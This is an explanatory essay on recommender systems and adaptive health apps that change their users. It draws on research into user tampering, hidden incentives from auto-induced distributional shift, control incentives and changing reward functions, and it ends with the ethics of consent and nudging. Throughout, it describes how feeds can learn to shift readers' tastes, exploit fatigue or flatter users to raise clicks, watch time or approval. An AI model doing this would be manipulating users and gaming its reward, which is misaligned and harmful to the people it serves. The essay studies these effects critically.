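# Adaptive systems that learn to change their users

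## What does it mean for a system to change the person it serves?

Many digital services use each person's past responses to choose what to give them next. News feeds, video sites, some chatbots and phone apps that prompt people to exercise work this way. This practice can be called closed-loop personalization, because each response feeds back into the next choice.

Suppose a news feed's operator counts clicks, and a reader clicks on two stories in ten. The feed can raise that to four in ten by learning that she cares about cycling and showing her more of it. It can also do so by showing her stories that are plentiful and cheap to produce, such as crime reports, week after week until she acquires a taste for them. The operator's figures look the same either way, but only the crime reports change the reader's tastes to suit the feed.

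Computer scientists who study recommendation have mostly treated that acquired taste as a hazard. Health researchers write software intended to change people, with their agreement, and run trials to measure whether it does. The two groups use much the same techniques but describe them differently.

### The feedback loop

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) describes the loop for a real product, the featured news panel on Yahoo's front page. When a visitor arrives, the algorithm takes in some facts about the visitor and each available article, then picks an article based on the results of earlier visits. It counts a click as 1 and no click as 0, and revises its estimates accordingly. It gets no information about the articles it didn't show, so it sometimes has to show articles that look second-best to find out how often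 visitors click them.

An *action* is whatever the system does at its turn, here choosing an article. The *reward* is the number the system is trained to increase, here clicks. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions, and learning means revising that rule. The *state* is the situation in which the system acts, and most of what matters about it is inside the reader's head. *User state* is anything in a person that shapes their responses, including preferences, beliefs, mood, habits, and fatigue.

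A system has only indirect evidence of a user's state. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe a typical form of this evidence, a table of recent clicks sorted by content category and time window, such as the last hour or day. They give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, while Bob clicked because his friends are in the photographs. The system's records of the two are identical, so it has no basis for treating them differently when it next offers an article on federal politics, though Alice is more likely to open it.

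One more term matters a great deal later on. The *optimization horizon* is how many future steps of reward count when the system learns which action is best. Engineers often set it with a discount factor, written γ, between 0 and 1. The system then maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the present action and the later terms are the rewards that follow. With γ at 0, only the present click counts. With γ at 0.9, a click ten steps away is worth about a third of a click now, and with γ at 0.99 it is worth about nine tenths.

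The algorithm that Li and colleagues built is a *contextual bandit*, which sits at the short end of this scale. Except on visits used for exploring, it picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the current context. Exploring improves its later choices, but its model does not allow for the article a reader sees today to change that reader. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010), which deals with the same Yahoo panel, makes this assumption explicit by treating visits and click probabilities as approximately independent draws from one fixed distribution.

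*Reinforcement learning*, in its full form, drops that assumption. It credits an action with later rewards, including those that arrive because the action changed the state. This suits it to chess, where a sacrifice may bring an advantage ten moves later. The same mathematics applies when the action changes a reader instead of a chessboard.

### Three ways to raise the same number

Clicks can go up because the system has learned a preference the reader already had, because the reader's preferences have changed, or because the reader behaves differently while still wanting the same things.

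The Yahoo experiment is an unusually clear case of a system learning users' tastes without changing them. Li and colleagues tested their algorithm on a log of over 33 million events, using traffic in which Yahoo had picked the articles at random, and it earned 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored who the visitor was. Those visitors never saw a page the algorithm had chosen, so it cannot have changed them, and the gain must come from matching articles to tastes they already had. In a test on live users, where the algorithm decides what people read for weeks, some of the gain could come from changes in their tastes.

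Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. As an example of a changed interest, they cite evidence that people who have seen a fake news story later rate it as more accurate, and they presume that interest in such content grows too. They also note that a media outlet's average click rate can rise without any individual reader changing, if its inflammatory pieces attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away. Finding out whether a system changes people therefore requires following the same people over time, rather than averaging over whoever visits each month.

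A change in someone's preferences is not harmful in itself. A music service that never led anyone to discover jazz would be a poor one, and Krueger and colleagues do not want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They object to a system that changes people's interests when its operator wanted it to better predict the interests they already had.

Then there are the cases in which only the measured behaviour moves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe a recommender that nudges people into a lengthy video series, because people are reluctant to abandon something they have already put hours into. Watch time rises out of something closer to compulsion than to interest. Fatigue can do similar work: at one in the morning a tired viewer lets the next episode play because stopping takes effort. (It can also push the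 number down. Someone who has had forty reminders to stretch may simply stop reading them, a weakening response known as habituation.)

In systems that learn from ratings, the equivalent is flattery. A chatbot that praises a weak essay may get a thumbs-up from the writer. The praise hasn't changed the writer's idea of a good essay, and the writer would take back the thumbs-up on learning how weak the essay is. Carroll and colleagues list approval alongside clicks and watch time as feedback that a system could game through manipulation. In each of these cases, the system has changed a temporary part of the user state or exploited an existing weakness, without changing what the person wants.

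It is difficult even in principle to tell whether a system has changed a person's preferences or only pushed their behaviour, because nobody observes preferences directly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which proposes a way to measure such changes, acknowledges that there is no ground truth for human preferences. Its method infers preferences from choices, using an assumed model of how people choose, and can be checked by comparing the model's predictions with what people do. This is a reasonable check on the predictions but a weaker one on the inferred preferences, since quite different motives can produce the same clicks, as with Alice and Bob.

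A rough practical test of whether someone's preferences have changed is whether the new behavior lasts. Tiredness passes after a night's sleep, but a real taste for crime reports should survive two weeks away from the feed and show up in what the reader picks elsewhere. Habits make the test less reliable, because people can keep a habit for years even though they would like to lose it.

### Where the worry came from

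In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that social media algorithms typically select content to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. He argues that the solution is to change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, rather than to show them what they already like, because a system can keep supplying a predictable person with items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in this respect. An algorithm that maximizes its reward therefore learns to modify its environment, which in this case is the user's mind. The consequences he names include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

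Russell's passage makes a claim about what an objective rewards and then a claim about recent history, and the first is much better supported. If a system can shift people, and if later clicks count in its favour, then shifting them can be the higher-scoring policy. Predictability alone is not enough, because a reader who predictably clicks on nothing earns the operator nothing. The reader has to click reliably on something the feed has plenty of. Russell offers no measurements for the historical claim, and neither the passage nor its endnote cites a study in which a feed moved its users towards the extremes.

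Russell is more careful in the endnote than in the text about which algorithms have the effect. He allows that a simple supervised learner, which learns from past examples to predict clicks, may not have it unless the learner is inside an A/B testing framework. In such a framework, a company runs two versions on different users and keeps the one that scores better. The exception makes sense because, when a test runs for weeks, each version's score reflects any changes it has caused in its users. Russell says bandits and reinforcement learning algorithms will have the effect if they use a representation of user state, even an implicit one such as the history of interactions.

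Including bandits is debatable. Krueger and colleagues argue that a learner which counts only immediate reward has no incentive to shift its users, because a shift can improve its performance only later. Such a learner may still change people by accident. Krueger and colleagues also warn that making a learner short-sighted is harder in practice than it sounds, so calling a system a "bandit" may not show that it lacks this incentive.

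Kasirzadeh and Evans named the hazard *user tampering*, which roughly means that a learned policy acts differently because its actions change the user's later preferences. A feed that shifts its readers' tastes is tampering in this sense only if the shift is part of the reason it learned the policy it did.

### Software that people ask to change them

Some systems change people on request. A *just-in-time adaptive intervention*, or JITAI, is digital support whose timing, content and amount adapt to a person's changing internal state and surroundings, under the definition in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health*. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health*, the protocol for a systematic review, gives the example of prompting an adult with social anxiety disorder to approach other people while in a public place. *A Gambling Just-In-Time Adaptive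 Intervention*, a trial protocol, classes such tools as "push" interventions, in which an algorithm determines when support arrives, as opposed to "pull" interventions, which people start when they feel the need.

Health researchers call each moment at which the app may act a *decision point*. The *distal outcome* is the long-term result the intervention is meant to improve, and the *proximal outcome* is a short-term result, measured soon after a decision point, that should lead to the distal one. For the anxiety app, the distal outcome might be a milder disorder in a year's time, and the proximal outcome a conversation this afternoon. In a commercial feed, the click is the obvious counterpart to the proximal outcome, but there may be no written statement of the long-term result the clicks are meant to have for the reader.

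Standard JITAIs follow fixed decision rules, such as sending a prompt whenever someone has been sitting for an hour. The University of Michigan's *Advancing mHealth with artificial intelligence* describes personalized JITAIs, which use reinforcement learning to revise their rules based on each participant's responses. These have the same feedback loop as a feed. The Michigan group is developing one to help young cancer patients keep taking their medication after a stem-cell transplant.

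The field is still young. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change*, a scoping review, covered 62 just-in-time adaptive interventions, with targets ranging from physical activity and diet to gambling. For 71% of them, researchers set out to evaluate whether the intervention was feasible, acceptable or usable, which comes well before showing that it works. More than half tailored their support solely to participants' self-reports.

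We can still learn about commercial systems from the trials, because the researchers state in advance which change they want to produce and then look for it in people who agreed to take part. In a micro-randomized trial, they also repeatedly randomize whether the app sends each participant a prompt, which separates the prompt's effect from what the person would have done anyway.

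## When does a learning system gain by changing its user?

A feed gains by changing a reader if she then clicks more than the feed could have got her to click without changing her, and if the extra clicks make up for those lost while changing her. In the crime-report example, the feed shows her weeks of stories she mostly ignores, followed by months of stories she reliably opens. Whether the feed gains from this depends heavily on how far ahead it counts clicks.

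### A diagram of the feed and its reader

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem in which arrows stand for cause and effect. Squares are decisions, diamonds are rewards, and circles are the other relevant variables. An arrow into a square marks something the system can observe when it decides. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses a small example in which an algorithm chooses posts, the posts affect a user's opinion, and the posts and opinion together determine clicks.

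Kasirzadeh and Evans draw a larger diagram that follows a feed through time. In its simplest version, the system observes the state Sₓ, its record of recent clicks at time x, and takes an action Aₓ, a recommendation. The state and action together determine the next state, Sₓ₊₁, the record after the user clicks or doesn't. The reward Rₓ comes from comparing the two records.

This version of the diagram has no variable for the reader. That is a mistake because click records can miss a reader's interests, as they do for the students Alice and Bob, whose records are identical. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a variable for those missing interests, written here as θₓ. One new arrow runs from θₓ to Sₓ₊₁, because interests affect clicks. Another runs from Aₓ to θₓ₊₁, because what people read can change what interests them. The diagram does not specify the strength or direction of that effect.

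Two kinds of route now lead from a recommendation to a reward:

Aₓ → Sₓ₊₁ → Rₓ

Aₓ → θₓ₊₁ → Sₓ₊₂ → Rₓ₊₁

On the upper route, the system recommends an article and the user clicks on it. On the lower route, the article shifts the user's interests in a way that raises the reward from the next recommendation. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat the upper route as intended and the lower route as the hazard. The lower route's reward comes one step later, at Rₓ₊₁, so a learner that counts only the present reward leaves it out.

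### What counts as an incentive to control someone's interests

A variable on such a route may carry an *instrumental control incentive*, meaning that the system can raise its reward by controlling that variable. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) formally defined the term in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* after finding a flaw in an earlier definition. The earlier definition included any variable the system would gain from setting at will, so a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it had no way to do so. The new definition includes only variables that the system's decision can affect.

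Their definition relies on an imagined mixture of two scenarios. Let U be the reward when the system follows its best policy. Now suppose that one variable, X, takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else goes on as before, and call the reward in that mixture U(X_d). There is a control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some situation that can arise and some alternative decision d give

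E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Say a feed shows a reader political posts and she clicks on four in ten. Had she seen the same posts while holding the opinions that a diet of gardening articles would have left her with, she would have clicked on two in ten. Half of those clicks therefore depend on what the posts did to her opinions. (The definition covers a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues point out that choosing a whole policy can count as one.)

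Carey and colleagues also prove that a diagram is compatible with a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. "Compatible" means that at least one way of putting numbers on the arrows produces the incentive, though other ways may not. For example, if a reader's opinions move but she clicks at the same rate before and after, there is no incentive even though the path exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans more loosely describe the incentive as present wherever there is such a path. A diagram without a path does rule the incentive out, but if there is a path, somebody still has to measure how people respond to find out whether the incentive is present.

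### Two definitions of user tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system has an *instrumental goal* to influence a variable in some way if the variable lies on a path of this kind and influencing it that way would raise the system's expected reward. They then give two definitions of user tampering.

Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at one time step or more. A system *exploits* tampering if its learned policy π differs in at least one state from a hypothetical policy π′:

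π(s) ≠ π′(s) for some state s.

Here π′ is the policy the same learning process would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later interests. Learnability is a property of the problem the engineers set, while exploitation is a property of the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans state explicitly that tampering can be learnable without any system learning it.

A researcher can apply the definition of exploitation as an experiment by deleting the arrow from action to interests, training again, and comparing the two policies. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody can hold real readers' interests fixed. Even in a simulator, training involves chance, so two runs in the same world can end up with different recommendations in some rarely visited state. A single mismatch between π and π′ is therefore poor evidence of tampering.

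When a feed changes its reader's tastes, it changes the chance that a given recommendation leads to a click. That chance belongs to the *transition function*, which governs how the environment, including the user, moves from one state to the next. The scoring rule stays fixed, because a click counts as 1 both before and after the reader acquires a taste for crime reports. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore reject classifying this as *reward function tampering*, an older worry in AI safety about systems that alter the rule by which they score outcomes, even though the user's response decides the score.

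Several proposed fixes for reward function tampering require that the hidden quantity being tampered with not affect the next state. A feed can't meet that condition because its state is a record of clicks, which depend on the user's interests. Removing the clicks would meet the condition, but the system could then no longer learn which recommendations work.

### A model in which preferences move

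Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the changing person into the mathematics directly. The usual model of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process or MDP, has one reward function that never changes. Their *Dynamic Reward MDP* is a tuple

⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions. Θ is the set of "cognitive states" a person can be in, which correspond closely to user states. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can have a different reward when the person's cognitive state changes. The transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) gives the joint probability of the next world state and the next cognitive state, given the current states and the action.

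Kasirzadeh and Evans use "reward function" to mean the system's fixed scoring rule, while Carroll and colleagues use it to mean the person's own evaluation, which can shift. If a reader develops a taste for crime reports, Kasirzadeh and Evans would call this a change in the transitions, and Carroll and colleagues would call the same event a change in the reward function.

Once evaluations can shift, somebody has to choose which of a person's successive selves does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight options. The one that best describes a feed trained by reinforcement learning is *real-time reward*, in which each step counts as the person sees it at that moment:

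U_RT = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, over H steps.

H is the optimization horizon. Clicks come in like this, since whoever clicks on Thursday is Thursday's reader, whatever Monday's reader would have thought.

People also change without any help from a feed, so a claim of influence needs a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use an *inaction policy*, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if it gives a different distribution over the course of their cognitive states:

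P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop).

An objective creates an *influence incentive* if this inequality holds for every policy that is optimal under it, so it creates no such incentive if even one optimal policy does not influence the person's development.

For an exercise app, doing nothing clearly means sending no prompts. For a feed, it is less obvious, since it could mean showing an empty page, a chronological list, or whatever is most popular. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use as their baseline the content that a site ranked by upvotes would show by default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters because whether a feed appears to be at fault can depend on the baseline.

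The definition is also deliberately broad, and includes small, welcome and accidental changes. Carroll and colleagues imagine an objective that rewards a system only for being random. The best policy then picks content at random, and if random content happens to change people, the objective has an influence incentive, even though none of the reward depends on the change. The objective would have no control incentive under Everitt and colleagues' definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) also distinguishes intention, which concerns a system's reasons for choosing its policy, from what optimal policies would gain by controlling a variable.

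### The conspiracy example

Carroll and colleagues illustrate their model with a man who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step the system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original outlook. Showing him the content scores −100 the first time, because he evaluates it as his old self, and +100 each later time, because by then he likes it.

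The comparison also needs a value for doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues give one in a companion example with the same mathematical structure, in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. Doing nothing in that example scores 10 per step before she has changed and −100 per step afterwards. Those values give the following totals.

| Horizon | Influence at every step | Do nothing at every step | Higher total |
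|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 100 | 30 | Influence |
| 4 | 200 | 40 | Influence |

Mixing these two strategies never does better than the better of them. Waiting a step before influencing him gives up one step of +100, and stopping after influencing him loses 100. At a horizon of 1 or 2, the best policy is to leave the man alone, and from 3 onwards it is to convert him at once and keep him converted. The man is the same in the second and third rows, so the best policy changes only because the system counts one more step.

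If the interaction has no set end, the same payoffs can be evaluated with a discount factor γ instead of a fixed horizon. Converting the user then has a higher value than leaving him alone when γ exceeds 0.55. At γ = 0.9, converting him is worth 800 and leaving him alone is worth 100.

These calculations add the man's scores from before and after the change as if they were on a common scale, even though he would disagree with his earlier self. Carroll and colleagues treat that as a contested assumption about human welfare. A system that counts clicks makes the assumption automatically, since it adds up his clicks from before and after.

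### Why a long enough horizon favours influence

Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues generalizes the example. It covers finite problems in which nothing happens by chance and the person has two possible cognitive states, an original one (θ_A) and an altered one (θ_B). In a situation the system can reach, one action permanently moves the person from θ_A to θ_B.

Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from situation s with the person in cognitive state θ. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s′ the situation just after the influence. The theorem's condition is that some policy π satisfies

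r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person, and ε is a positive number. If the condition holds, then maximizing real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the altered person yields more per step than the best the system can do with the original person, a system that looks far enough ahead does best by altering them.

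The proof considers the policy that goes straight to where it can influence the person, does so, and then follows π forever. It may do badly on the way, but only for a fixed number of steps, so the effect of that loss on the long-run average shrinks to zero. After that, its lead over any policy that leaves the person alone grows on average by more than ε per step, and eventually exceeds the early loss. Since a finite problem has only finitely many policies that leave the person alone, a single horizon is long enough for this policy to outperform all of them.

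In the conspiracy example, the gain is 90 per step (100 instead of 10) and the one-off loss is 200, so the lead after H steps is 90H − 200, which turns positive at the third step. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, because the man reverts when the system stops. The arithmetic still applies because each further dose of conspiracy content gains the system at least as much as it loses. A taste that took large losses to maintain would be less worth creating.

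Because the condition takes a maximum, a system gains by changing its user only if it can then do better than the best it could have done with the user as she is. A feed gains little by teaching a cyclist to like crime reports while it has plenty of good cycling stories, but it gains more once those run out. Improving the catalogue, or how stories are matched to users, can therefore remove the incentive to influence users without changing the system's objective.

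The theorem does not specify how long "sufficiently long" is, and it applies only where the altered user yields more than the original. Whether real users meet that condition is an empirical question.

### Do short horizons help?

Researchers have disagreed about whether shortening a system's horizon is the way to keep it from influencing its users. Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems short-sighted, while others produced examples in which even a one-step horizon leads to influence. A 2019 talk on YouTube's recommender described lengthening the horizon to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by separating three effects.

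A shorter horizon limits what a system can do to people. If it takes ten steps to teach someone a complicated idea, or to wear down a belief, a system that trains on five-step episodes can't finish. The system also gains less from influence, as in the conspiracy example, because it has less time to make up the initial loss. But a short horizon can also leave out bad effects that come later, and then the system does harm that one with a longer horizon would avoid.

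Clickbait is their example of the third effect. A misleading headline gets more engagement now than an honest one, but it makes the reader trust the feed less, so later recommendations get less engagement. A system that looks only one step ahead each time always picks clickbait, while one that looks further ahead picks real news. If the interaction has a fixed end, the best policy is to show news until the last step and then clickbait, because no later recommendations can suffer from the lost trust. Reminder apps plausibly have the same tradeoff between immediate and later responses. An app that counts only whether someone stretches in the next half hour should send every reminder that helps at all, which will wear out the person's attention.

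Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploitation gives an odd result in this example. If the arrow from recommendations to the reader's trust were removed, clickbait would have no downside, so the system would always serve it. A far-sighted feed that serves honest news to keep its readers' trust therefore acts differently because of its effect on them. Taken literally, the definition counts this as exploiting user tampering, though most readers would be glad of it.

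The clickbait example also shows that Krueger and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues partly mean different things by "incentive". The one-step system gains nothing from the reader's disillusionment, which comes too late to count, so it has no incentive in the narrow sense to cause that disillusionment. But its best policy still causes it, which is enough for an influence incentive in the broad sense.

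Intermediate horizons aren't safe either. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which the system can't influence the person at a horizon of 1. At longer horizons it can, but it receives a reward of −10 on each of the first two steps. The rewards after that are 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step, while leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 on every step. Influence gives the higher total only at horizons from 6 to 15. A real platform can influence people in many ways at once, each favored over its own range of horizons, so an operator who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait may reach a horizon at which the system gains by encouraging addictive use.

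### How short-sighted systems become far-sighted

A system's horizon is also hard to tell, because a "step" may be a single post or an evening's worth of posts. In the small diagram of Everitt and colleagues, the algorithm makes one decision about a series of posts, which affects the user's opinion, and that opinion affects the clicks. All of this happens within a single step, so a system can have a control incentive even with a nominal horizon of 1.

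The choice of metric can have a similar effect. Carroll and colleagues consider a recommender that picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube was doing in 2016. The recommender doesn't plan ahead, but the operator repeatedly trains the predictor on data from the last version of the system and deploys the new version. Each round estimates the long-run value of every choice under the current policy, then switches to the choices with the highest estimates. This is policy iteration, a standard way of solving reinforcement learning problems, and with accurate enough estimates it converges on the policy that full reinforcement learning would have found. In practice, estimates are noisy, audiences keep changing, and platforms filter and re-rank the results, all of which weakens the argument to an unknown degree. Even so, how far ahead the system effectively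 optimizes probably depends on the period the metric covers rather than on how far ahead the algorithm plans.

Krueger and colleagues found a third way, through the training procedure. They studied *auto-induced distributional shift*, a change in the data a learner receives that is caused by the learner's own behaviour. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, a working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the collisions it predicts. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a learner would come to exploit these shifts even when its designers had set it up to ignore the future.

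The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. In each round, the learner cooperates or defects. Defecting adds half a point to its score in that round and subtracts a full point in the next.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

A learner that always defects averages −½ per round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so each learner should defect to gain the immediate half point. Cooperation is the failure here because it means the learner is giving up immediate reward for later reward.

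Ordinary learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common method that runs many learners side by side and, every few steps, overwrites the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the learners often ended up cooperating when the population was large and copying was frequent. The reward and the discount factor hadn't changed, but a learner that happened to have cooperated in the previous round started the scoring round in a better position, scored higher and got copied. Copying therefore favored cooperation for its benefit in the next round, which the learners' own updates ignored.

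A control experiment partly supports this account. Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer procedure that adjusts learners to maximize their total reward over a set number of steps, and cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. But population-based training produced some cooperation even when it copied after every step, so the longer time span can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before and is receiving the benefit.

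Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, can be misled by the same correlation even without an outer procedure. Krueger and colleagues gave the learner a memory of a bad defection and started every run as though it had just cooperated. It then ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. Without this contrived setup, it always learned to defect.

They also built a toy news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing an article raises that reader type's interest in the topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. The audience would therefore shift anyway, so the experiment tests only whether selection makes it shift more. Over 20 trials, a population of 20 recommenders selected for accuracy learned to predict clicks faster than the same recommenders without selection. It also changed readers' interests faster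 and further, and the mix of readers faster. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time; less accurate ones shifted their audience less with selection than without. The result also required a fairly even mix of readers at the start, and readers' loyalty to the site had to change faster than their interests.

A/B testing selects among versions much as population-based training does, and this similarity supports Russell's exception for simple learners. The selection pressure is probably weaker in A/B testing, because population-based training repeatedly copies entire networks within one training run, while a product team may compare a handful of versions in a month.

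### From incentive to behaviour

Even if a system has an incentive in any of these senses, it may not find or follow the strategy that the incentive favours. Theorem 1 describes optimal policies, which training rarely produces. To learn that converting the conspiracy sceptic increases total reward, a system has to try it, take the loss of 100, and carry on long enough to see the gain. In the example this takes two steps, but a change that takes twenty well-chosen recommendations in a row is hard to discover by trial and error unless each one brings some reward of its own. Carey and colleagues acknowledge that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and on the assumption that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it.

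Krueger and colleagues use four terms to describe whether an incentive exists and how a learner responds to it. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would raise performance. It is *revealed* to a learner that would pick up the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* from one that would not. It is *pursued* only if the learner adopts the behaviour. For instance, a recommender that would perform better without its hard-to-predict users might still never drive them away, because it can't learn which articles would do so or because improving its predictions would improve its performance more.

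Kasirzadeh and Evans expect advanced reinforcement learning systems to pursue the incentive to change their users, and a Q-learning recommender did so in their simulation. A deployed feed that shows no sign of steering its users is harder to interpret, because the incentive may be absent or hidden, or the system may not yet have had the capacity, data or luck to act on it. In the last case, a larger model or a longer training run could lead the system to steer users, even with the same objective.

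## When is changing a person the service they asked for?

Maths tutors, therapy chatbots and running coaches are useful only if they change their users. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning system that chooses the order of a student's exercises. It has an incentive to change what the student believes, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. An influence incentive therefore can't be a fault in itself, and something else must distinguish the tutor from the feed that gives its reader a taste for crime reports.

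The reward numbers alone can't separate them. In the Dynamic Reward MDP of Carroll and colleagues, the conspiracy sceptic and the tired woman with the AI trainer are the same problem, yet many people would want the feed to leave him alone and the trainer to nudge her. A rule that looks only at the scores treats the two alike, so it must get at least one of them wrong. (The verdict on the trainer is open to dispute, since the woman does say she wants no nudges.)

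The model omits facts that distinguish the cases, such as whether she signed up for the nudges and whether he knew what the feed was doing. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several such facts as tests.

### Consent before, approval after

The simplest test is whether the person agreed to the goal beforehand. Carroll and colleagues suggest that someone could meaningfully consent to influence by asking a recommender to get them to learn more mathematics. If they then spend their evenings watching calculus lectures instead of football highlights, the recommender has provided the service they asked for.

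Consent gets harder to interpret as time passes. Suppose a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues use this case to show that the assistant must either override what she wants now or abandon what she asked for then, and her original consent doesn't settle which. The philosopher L. A. Paul also argues that we have no rational basis for choosing experiences that will change the values we use to choose. If she is right, consent to a deep change carries less weight than consent to a small one. Someone who agrees to an app that prompts them to brush their teeth for longer can predict fairly well how it will change them.

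Judging a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards avoids the problem of foresight. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a test of this kind for *nudges*, which steer people by changing how a choice looks without removing any options, as when a cafeteria lists its healthy dishes first. In Pettigrew's paraphrase (*Nudging for changing selves*, 2023), a nudge is legitimate if the person would assent to it afterwards, given time to reflect, all the relevant evidence and freedom from irrational ways of thinking. The test suits a man who would rather stay on his warm sofa on a winter night but will be glad if something gets him out for a run.

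A person's approval is an unreliable test of a nudge when the nudge changes the values they judge it by. Pettigrew imagines a man who prefers to stay child-free, and a government that nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is now glad of the nudge, so it passes the test, even though the government pushed him towards a goal he didn't have. The conspiracy sceptic is a similar case, because once converted he approves of the content that converted him.

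Better information helps when people were mistaken about what would serve their ends, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that it leaves open how to assist someone whose informed preferences change. It also isn't obvious which ways of thinking to exclude as irrational. Pettigrew's example is a nudge to raise a monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether the saver would assent without irrational habits depends on whether heavy discounting of the future is such a habit or a legitimate preference, and theorists disagree about that.

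### Asking both selves

A natural fix is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. This rules out the nudge towards adoption, because the child-free man would have refused it. It also means that the future self's approval isn't enough to justify whatever produced that self. Pettigrew still finds a problem with the simple version. His theory of choice weights a person's values at different times and combines them into one judgement, which Carroll and colleagues consider real progress. They add that somebody has to choose the weights, and that a person who reconsiders them at every decision may make inconsistent plans.

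Requiring a person's approval both before and after a change can also be too strict. The tired woman on the couch rejects the trainer's nudges beforehand, so the trainer isn't allowed to send any, no matter how grateful she would be afterward.

The test can also be too lax, because the earlier self may already be a product of the system. A reader whose tastes a feed narrowed last year may approve of further narrowing both before and after it happens. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) deals with *adaptive preferences*, wants that unintentionally adjust to what a person can get, as when the fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Adapting is often sensible, as when an injured runner comes to love swimming. But when a feed controls what is on offer, its users' contentment is poor evidence that it is serving them well. A single check at the start of the latest update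 can't reveal this, so anyone applying the test needs to go back to before the system had much effect.

### Covert means and natural change

Other tests look at how the change came about. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes rational persuasion as influence with transparent goals that respects the other person's autonomy. A doctor who says "I think you should stop smoking, and here is why" gives the patient reasons to weigh, which the patient can reject. If the patient does stop, it is hard to object to the change.

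Ruling out every hidden influence is much harder than ruling out lies. Parmer (2022) describes a surgeon who suspects that her patient will give the drawbacks of an operation too much weight. She can tell him that four in five comparable patients are free of cancer for at least five years, or that one in five continue to suffer from it. Both statements are true, and she will fully explain the drawbacks either way, but the first makes him more likely to consent. She has to phrase the odds somehow, so a ban on framing would prevent her from giving them at all.

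Al, Hey and colleagues (2023), in *Changing patient preferences toward better trial recruitment*, discuss a real trial to help pregnant women quit smoking. It told visitors to its website that they might "miss out on" eight free counselling sessions if they didn't enrol. This wording exploits loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. Together with other influences of the same kind, it nearly tripled enrolment. Al and colleagues argue that such wording need not undermine autonomy if the women would still stand by their decision after reflecting critically on how they reached it. They treat regret as a warning sign. They also suggest presuming that an influence is acceptable if it resembles uncontroversial influences in daily life. That presumption is less helpful for feeds and chatbots, which are themselves a large part of daily life and are controversial.

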